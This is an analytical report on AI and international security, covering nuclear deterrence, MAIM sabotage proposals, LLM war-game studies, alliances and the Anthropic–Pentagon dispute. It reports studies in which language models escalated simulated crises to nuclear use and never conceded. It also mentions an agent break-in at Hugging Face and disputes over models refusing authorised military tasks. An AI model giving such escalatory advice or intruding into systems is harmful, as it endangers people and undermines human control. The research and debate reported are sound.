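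Even a brilliant plan would take time to carry out, because factories would have to make the machines and troops or robots would have to get into position. If the rival were six months behind and the work took two years, the rival would have its own superintelligence for the last eighteen months. For the lead to be decisive, the leader's system would have to speed up manufacturing as much as it sped up research, or disable the rival by a means that needed very little manufacturing, such as a cyberattack. A cyberattack would be quicker, but a rival that suspected one was coming could disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

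## Whether nuclear deterrence and crisis stability survive

Even a large lead in AI gives a state little freedom to act against a nuclear-armed rival that can still strike back. A race could make nuclear war more likely if AI helped one side find the missiles the other would use to retaliate, if a state attacked because it expected to lose the race, or if a crisis escalated out of control because of fast machines and bad advice. None of this has happened, so the evidence consists of physics, arguments about incentives and simulated crises.

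### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Seawater absorbs most radio waves and light within a short distance, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. The quietest submarines make little more noise than the sea around them. AI could help through data fusion, which combines clues that mean nothing on their own, such as a faint sound at one underwater microphone, a slight magnetic disturbance and a wake in a satellite radar image. If the background noise varies randomly from one microphone to the next, combining 100 recordings makes a steady sound stand out about ten times as clearly as it does in one.

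Better software could also let each sensor detect a submarine from further away. Suppose a navy has to watch 5 million square kilometres of ocean. If its sensors have a range of 10 kilometres, each covers about 314 square kilometres, and the navy needs at least 16,000 of them. If the range doubles, each sensor covers four times the area, and the navy needs about 4,000.

On land, mobile missile launchers survive by moving. An hour after a satellite sees it, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, that area is only about 35 square kilometres. Frequent satellite passes are useful only if someone can search the pictures in time, and AI can do that much faster than human analysts.

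The record of hunting mobile missile launchers is mixed. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew many missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a later survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any. In June 2025, Israel claimed to have put about half of Iran's launchers out of action. But Israeli aircraft flew over Iran almost unopposed, which no air force could expect to do over Russia or China.

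*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a more dramatic future for submarines, in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not predict whether or when it will happen.

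Thinking ten times as fast would probably not produce results ten times as fast, because people still have to test sensors at sea. If a fifth of the time needed to develop a sensor goes on sea trials that AI can't shorten, making everything else ten times as fast makes the whole process only about 3.6 times as fast. Software also can't recover a sound that fades before it reaches any sensor. And a navy with a better sensor design must still manufacture thousands of sensors, place them in seas its rival may patrol, and supply them with power and communications. The rival could notice the ships laying the sensors and cut the cables that connect them.

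The rival can also use AI to design quieter machinery or underwater drones that imitate a submarine's sound. A navy looking for ten submarines among ninety convincing decoys would have to follow a hundred contacts. But the hiding side has a lasting disadvantage, because a submarine's hull has to stay hard to find for about forty years, while the software behind a sensor can improve every month.

A disarming attacker would also have to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at the same moment. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of locating each. If those chances are independent, it will locate all ten only 35 percent of the time. Even if the chance for each is 99 percent, at least one submarine will survive nearly one time in ten, and a single Columbia-class submarine will carry 16 missiles. The chances may not be independent, because a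 method that finds one submarine might find all of the same type. But a leader considering such an attack could not test whether the method does so without alerting the other side.

Smaller forces are more exposed. China has about half a dozen missile submarines, and only some are at sea at any time. If two were at sea, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding each would find both 81 percent of the time. Losing its submarines would not disarm China, which also has hundreds of missiles on land, but China has more reason than the United States to worry about better sensors.

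The fear that AI will expose a state's nuclear forces could do harm long before AI can do so. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and of missile defences that could stop a retaliatory strike. A government that fears either may build more warheads or adopt launch on warning, which means preparing to fire as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. Launch on warning makes a false alarm much more dangerous. No public evidence shows that AI can expose a large nuclear power's forces today, but a navy can't prove to its own government that a rival hasn't secretly learned to track its submarines.

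### Attacking before the rival wins

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower its rivals in most conflicts but not stop nuclear retaliation, while a "strategic monopoly" would let it stop retaliation too. A rival watching from outside might not know which to expect, and fear of a strategic monopoly could lead it to attack early.

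Governments and thinkers have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, so these examples show only that people find the reasoning tempting.

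Katzke and Futerman treat this temptation as a reason not to race, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try. Superintelligence then arrives later, if at all. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to damage.

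Sabotage could range from quiet interference to open war. The table's first two columns follow their proposal, and the third gives a judgement about each step.

| Step | Examples | Weakness as a deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages or hacking their phones | Does not slow the project by itself |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model during training, or making its chips fail more often | The target may blame a bug and carry on |
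| Open cyberattack | Deleting code or shutting down cooling and power | The target can repair the damage and retaliate |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | The target may treat it as the start of a war |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI | The two states may already be at war |

They expect cyberattacks to be enough in most cases, and want states to get better at them so that nobody needs missiles. They also want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, allow inspections, and build large data centres far from cities. Burying a data centre would protect it, but they estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. They want states to agree not to bury data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States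 and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence has a serious flaw. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate, provided its forces survive. A state relying on MAIM must strike first, during peacetime, based on an estimate of what a rival's software will be able to do, because it may be too late if the state waits for proof.

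### Whether sabotage would work

Delaney tests the MAIM proposal in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He considers the case where the United States leads and China must decide whether to interfere, though the roles could be reversed. In that case, MAIM works only if China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, if China acts on that fear, and if the United States gives way.

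China would first have to see what was happening. It has capable intelligence services, and Delaney doubts that American companies can keep their progress secret. He also expects the leap to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to notice. But he reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent. They could know exactly what American companies were building and still not consider it a threat.

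China's leaders would also have to judge the project a mortal threat, which Delaney defines as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. An American promise not to exploit a decisive lead would not reassure them much, because nobody could enforce it once the United States had the lead. Delaney suggests that American developers could build their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept this limit.

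China's nuclear arsenal is its best reason to stay calm. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable it. China could keep its launch systems off outside networks, and an attempt to block every missile with tiny drones would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. If China trusts its submarines and launchers to survive a first strike, it also has less reason to bomb data centres preventively. Better sensors would give it more reason to do so if they undermined that trust.

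Sabotage might not stay limited. Governments already tolerate much hacking, but a missile strike on American soil would be new. Data centres serve the economy and increasingly the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop a training run could look like an attempt to blind the US military before a war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often fails unpredictably, which helps a saboteur hide an attack, but a state can't be deterred by an attack it mistakes for a bug. It might also blame a rival for a real bug. In a crisis, a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face could easily look like sabotage.

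There is also no clear threshold for an attack. A missile launch is a single event, but a company can add chips and automate a little more research each month without doing anything that obviously justifies bombing. Delaney replies that unclear limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot one down, yet the risk makes Russia more careful. A state can also show its limits by starting with small attacks, but this works only if the target understands the message and the first attacks cause no unexpected damage.

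Finally, the United States would have to back down. Delaney argues that most Americans would probably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate China, and that China could make a deal easier by also stopping its own project. But American hardliners could present any pause as surrender, and officials might dismiss the threat because China didn't follow through on many of its past "final warnings."

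Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to become nearly powerless at about 70 percent. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of success. They also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which would not always mean war but is the case in which war is most likely. These estimates are one person's guesses, but they imply that MAIM would lead to a dangerous confrontation twice for every three times it succeeds.

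Making sabotage safer would also make a lead harder to protect. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want AI companies to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that could watch a project and disrupt it by hacking would have less need for missiles. But weaker security makes models easier to steal. Someone who wants the United States to race would instead harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Neither policy would both protect a lead and make the rival feel safe.

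### War games with language models

Governments are more likely to ask AI for advice about nuclear weapons than to give it control of them. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to try to find out what AI would advise.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments. In each run, eight countries controlled by copies of the same model interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios: no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

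All five models escalated, often suddenly, and tended to get into arms races. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The worst escalation came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief by the same team, cites this as evidence that such training matters. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the models that militaries could buy today.

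Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model and tested ways to reduce its escalation. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider ways to de-escalate before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per country per game, disappeared. Lowering the setting that controls how random the model's answers are also reduced the score, by up to 48 percent.

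From this, Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if 50 words can make a model much more cautious, another 50 might make it much more aggressive, and a staff under pressure to show resolve could write them without noticing the effect. The experiment also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would score well.

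In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in simulated crises. The two powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose their actions secretly and at the same time, and could depart from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an "accident" made a move more severe than the player had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended.

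The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. In 76 percent, at least one threatened an all-out nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two, accidents turned severe moves by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear moves only 25 percent of the time.

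GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Even so, a model that is cautious in a test without a deadline may not be cautious in a crisis, when governments usually face one.

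The rules explain much of the high rate of nuclear use. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and it won outright if it gained enough. A player that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models also had no real cities to lose. But the rules don't explain everything, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns.

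### Why another test found so little nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, had different results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording and asking every question five times. This produced about 380,000 answers, including some on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

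Much of the difference from Payne's result arises because he counted games in which nuclear weapons were used, rather than individual answers. His games averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use nuclear weapons in about 47 percent of games. His rules, and opponents that kept escalating, could account for much of the rest.

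The most useful finding is that the answers were unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that a second attempt might have produced the opposite. Asking many times would reveal the problem, but people may not do that in a crisis.

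The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

Even the language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear attack in a board game. Given the same English question about a side that was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Launching was the best move under the game's rules because the victim could not retaliate,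 so these rates don't show how often the models would recommend a launch in a real crisis. Touchent presented the choice as a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

Models do not always escalate. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with a human participant in a simulated dispute over Taiwan. In the first round, the person playing the United States sent a ship through the Taiwan Strait, and so did Claude and Gemini. Mistral and Qwen chose exercises with allies, which the game's designers rated as equally severe. None of these four models chose cyberattacks or military strikes, though both were available.

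No simulation can show how often a model would start a real war. The games had no real consequences, and a military would use different versions of the models with its own instructions and data. More importantly, none of the experiments measured whether leaders follow the advice. Exercises like those that could test human review of targets would help measure this. Until someone runs them, the games support only the conclusion that current models give inconsistent advice about nuclear crises and that small changes in the question can alter it.

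### The case that deterrence will hold

Leaders have strong reasons to keep launch decisions for themselves. Few would give a machine the power to destroy their country, and a system that could launch without them would weaken their authority. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will stay in control of these decisions. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

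These promises are believable, but they cover only the final decision. A president who decides personally may still rely on a summary that software wrote, as commanders did when they sent US forces after a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false report. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders may rely increasingly on such systems' recommendations.

Fear of a surprise attack also gives governments a reason to automate. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. The promises of human control will therefore be hardest to keep if AI also makes missiles easier to find, and so more vulnerable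 to a surprise attack.

Better warning could make a crisis safer. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Software that checked satellite data against radar might have spotted the error sooner and given leaders more time. Kreps hopes for a similar benefit from AI forecasts that help rivals understand each other's moves.

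But Petrov could not confirm his judgement when he made it, and a warning that seemed more certain might have been harder to doubt. Better warning calms a crisis if governments use the extra minutes to check the evidence, but worsens it if they use them to launch sooner. Satellites that warn a state of an attack can also help it find a rival's launchers, so they may alarm the rival even if they reassure the state that owns them.

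Advocates of superiority also reply more broadly that a clear lead deters war because nobody starts a war they expect to lose. The early Cold War partly supports this. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, but it did cause a serious crisis by blockading West Berlin. In 1962, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. That lead may have helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, but he probably sent them partly to narrow the gap.

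The effect of a lead depends on which forces it threatens. Drones that can sink an invasion fleet make an attack on Taiwan less attractive without endangering China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A lead in finding submarines is harder to limit to conventional forces. The US Navy would want to track Chinese attack submarines in a war over Taiwan, but the same sensors would also detect the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and China would have only US assurances that the Navy did not intend to sink them.

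## Whether allies and suppliers remain reliable

The United States depends on other countries and private companies for much of its military AI. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, using Dutch machines. In a war with China, American forces would probably fly from bases in Japan and rely on Japanese and Australian aircraft to help them find submarines. Private companies own the leading AI models and can refuse military contracts.

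The case for a buildup assumes that allies stay on the same side and keep sharing data, chips and bases. It also assumes that they keep shared technology from leaking to rivals and don't use it in ways that drag the leading state into a war. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies depends on all of these conditions at once. An ally can meet one and fail another, for example by staying loyal but letting technology leak. In 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC discovered that a chip it had made for another customer had ended up in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. TSMC stopped supplying that customer and informed Washington.

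### The alliance dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described two risks that every member of an alliance faces. Its ally may change sides or fail to help when needed, which he called abandonment, or may draw it into a war over interests it doesn't share, which he called entrapment. Reducing one risk usually increases the other. Firm promises make an ally less likely to leave, but they make it bolder because it expects help. In July 1914, Germany feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only dependable great-power ally, and promised to support it against Serbia. About a month later, Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

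Taking a hard line against China reassures an ally that fears the United States will abandon it, but alarms one that fears being drawn into a war. It may also make China arm faster. A more conciliatory approach has the opposite effects. An American agreement with China to slow down military AI could therefore make Taiwan feel less safe even if it made a war less likely.

For the leader, abandonment could mean an ally closing its bases or selling chipmaking equipment to the rival. Entrapment could start with an ally's drone boats, running on shared software, sinking a Chinese patrol ship. For the ally, abandonment could mean losing access to American software during a war, and entrapment could mean its radar data being used to guide an American strike it opposes.

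Allies can weigh these risks very differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ally has a 10 percent chance of being attacked in the next decade, and a 40 percent chance that its protector would then stay out. Its risk of fighting alone is 4 percent. If it merges its sensors and command software with its protector's, the chance that the protector stays out falls to 10 percent, which cuts the risk of fighting alone to 1 percent. But the chance of being drawn into one of the protector's other wars rises from 2 percent to 7 percent. A country that might not survive fighting alone could reasonably accept that trade-off. If the ally's chance of being attacked were only 1 percent, merging would cut its risk of fighting alone by just 0.3 percentage points, while its risk of being drawn into another war would still rise by 5 points.

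Rubin, in a 2026 article that uses Snyder's theory, argues that fear of entrapment can excuse a state from its treaty duty to defend an ally. The excuse applies if the state reasonably believes that the ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it can't reduce that danger. Fast autonomous weapons would make this excuse easier to claim, since the state could say that a machine started the fight.

AI also makes it easier to abandon an ally. A country that has received a tank can keep using it after a quarrel, at least until it needs spare parts, but a supplier can cut off a data feed or an online model within minutes. Because the supplier can restore the service a week later, cutting it off harms the supplier less than leaving the alliance would.

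### When partners withheld help

The clearest recent example is the American pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine. After a public argument between Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House on 28 February 2025, the United States suspended military aid and then, around 5 March, intelligence sharing. It also blocked Ukrainian accounts on a US government service that supplied satellite images from the American company Maxar. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

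At about the same time, Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Their offensive was already under way, so it is uncertain how much the pause helped them. Ukraine also has no defence treaty with the United States, so the pause is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a NATO member. But the pause showed countries that use American data how quickly they could lose access to it.

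Allies have also withheld help from the United States. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to take part in American strikes it considered illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied the report. During the 2026 war with Iran, Spain refused to let American forces attack from bases on its territory. Britain also refused at first, then allowed the use of its bases against Iranian missile sites. These governments feared entrapment, and their refusals did not depend on AI. But allies have more to withhold when the United States uses AI for targeting, because it needs data from many places.

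Disagreements about rules could have a similar effect. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed it. The United States did not, though it had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. An ally that requires human approval for each attack may be unable to pass its data to an American system that doesn't. NATO has managed such differences in rules before. Most of its members, but not the United States, have joined the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions. The convention lets countries that join it fight alongside countries that still use them.

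### When cooperation held

Two weeks after the United States resumed intelligence sharing with Ukraine, NATO completed its purchase of a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir. The alliance took only about six months to go from defining its requirements to buying the software, which is very fast for NATO. Its members had just seen the United States cut Ukraine off, and they still chose an American system for their main operational headquarters. They may have trusted the United States not to do the same to them, or found no European system as good.

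Australia, Britain and the United States share military AI through their security partnership, AUKUS. In a 2023 trial in Britain, the three countries flew drones in one swarm, exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. They have also worked on common software to process sonar data from their submarine-hunting aircraft. In 2024, the United States exempted Britain and Australia from many of its arms export licence requirements. The Trump administration began a review of AUKUS in June 2025, which worried Australia, but decided later that year to continue the partnership.

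Cooperation on chips has also largely held. In 2018, the Netherlands licensed the sale of one of its most advanced lithography machines to a Chinese customer, but let the licence lapse after American pressure, and the machine never shipped. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan added restrictions on other chipmaking equipment, at some cost to their own companies. Both governments may be less willing to accept such costs now that Trump has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

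American alliances have also lasted unusually long. According to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, alliances formed between other states from 1815 to 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, while the American alliances formed after the Second World War have lasted more than forty. This is good evidence that the treaties will survive, but weaker evidence that allies will share their best data or software, which most alliance treaties don't require.

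### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

States also depend on private suppliers, with whom they have no mutual defence treaties. The most serious dispute with a supplier so far concerned Anthropic's model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account of how it began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

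In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran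 the next day.

The Pentagon argued mainly that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a four-page memorandum, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

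A better version of the argument concerns military planning, whatever Anthropic's motives. Commanders plan around what their tools will do, so a restriction whose meaning the supplier can dispute adds uncertainty at a bad time. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

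Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of former officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the designation "a category error" because the power to make it exists to protect the country from foreign adversaries.

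### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. She also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fear. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here".

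On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", which the court read as including a supplier without hostile intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes passages in which Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. He held that the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

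The rulings can both be right about the technology, because a company may be unable to change a model after delivery and yet have trained it beforehand to refuse certain requests. But the risk of refusal is not unique to Anthropic, because its competitors also train their models to refuse some requests. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon already tests each model before using it, which can reduce the risk, but no test can cover every request that might come up in a war.

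The case was still open in late 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the ruling extends a law meant for hostile foreigners to practically every government contractor. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

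Michael has not softened his view. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The ban he describes is much broader than the two restrictions in the California court's account, and a supplier that refused all weapons work would be far less useful to an army. The White House has been friendlier. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House met Anthropic and five other companies on 3 December to discuss their voluntary accord on AI safety.

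### Replacing one supplier

Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude. The Pentagon's chief information officer later moved the deadline to 29 September, but parts of the armed forces wanted to finish earlier. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a memo telling them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Breaking Defense obtained the memo. Its article *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that even identifying every use would be hard, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that a program it uses relies on Claude.

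Within a month, contractors heard that they could ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, argued that they needed Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The NSA kept its access despite the ban.

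On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. In the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline carried as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude had been hard to remove because it was built into Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

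Adding a model can be far quicker than removing one. A defence official told the Times that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models therefore encourages the Pentagon to quickly become dependent on models that may take months to remove.

It isn't clear how much the change disrupted operations. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has an interest in saying so, since his company runs Maven. No one has published a comparison of how well analysts worked before and after.

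The Pentagon had feared that its supplier would withdraw in the middle of a war, but the government ordered the withdrawal itself, a day before a war began, and then kept using the product for seven months. The fear may still be justified, because another company might behave differently, but the case shows that the customer can also be the unreliable party.

Several suppliers are safer than one, and the Pentagon has contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. But some problems could affect all of them at once. PBS reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in February that his company and most of the industry shared Anthropic's red lines. Even so, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The companies also rely heavily on chips from the same factories in Taiwan, so switching to a second model, which would help in a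 contract dispute, would not protect the Pentagon if those factories were lost.

Punishing Anthropic may have made other companies more obedient, but it may also make some wary of military work, since Hegseth's first announcement threatened Anthropic's civilian business as well. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, and from four technology trade associations whose members are companies the Pentagon needs.

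### Closer alliances or separate armies

A buildup could draw allies closer to the leading state. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, and those with a dangerous neighbour want the best available technology. Sharing it also makes the leading state less likely to abandon an ally, because if its forces rely on the ally's sensors, it could lose access to them by leaving. NATO's purchase of Maven and the AUKUS trials both fit this expectation.

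But the more an ally depends on the leader's software, the more it loses if the leader withdraws access. TVN24's Polish report *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites BBC findings that some allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven, so the American quarrel with Anthropic forced a change in a system those allies also use. The Trump administration also briefly cut foreigners off from Mythos, including some of its developers. Because services can disappear like this, an ally may want a substitute even if it doesn't expect a complete break with the United States.

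In a doctoral thesis at the University of Georgia, Leppo surveyed South Koreans on how a partner's reliability affected their view of an alliance. An unreliable partner lowered their trust in the agreement and made them want less military integration. But governments don't always follow public opinion on such matters, and South Korea still hosts American troops and faces an armed neighbour to the north.

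European governments have begun spending money to depend less on foreign arms suppliers. In May 2025, the European Union created a €150 billion loan programme for joint arms purchases. At least 65 percent of the parts, by cost, must come from the EU, a few closely associated countries or Ukraine. For more complex systems, including AI, the supplier must be able to change the design without restrictions from other countries. The EU thus wants to avoid limits set by foreign governments, much as the Pentagon wanted to avoid limits set by Anthropic. France has also arranged for Mistral, a French company, to supply its armed forces with AI models, and the German company Helsing builds AI for drones and combat aircraft.

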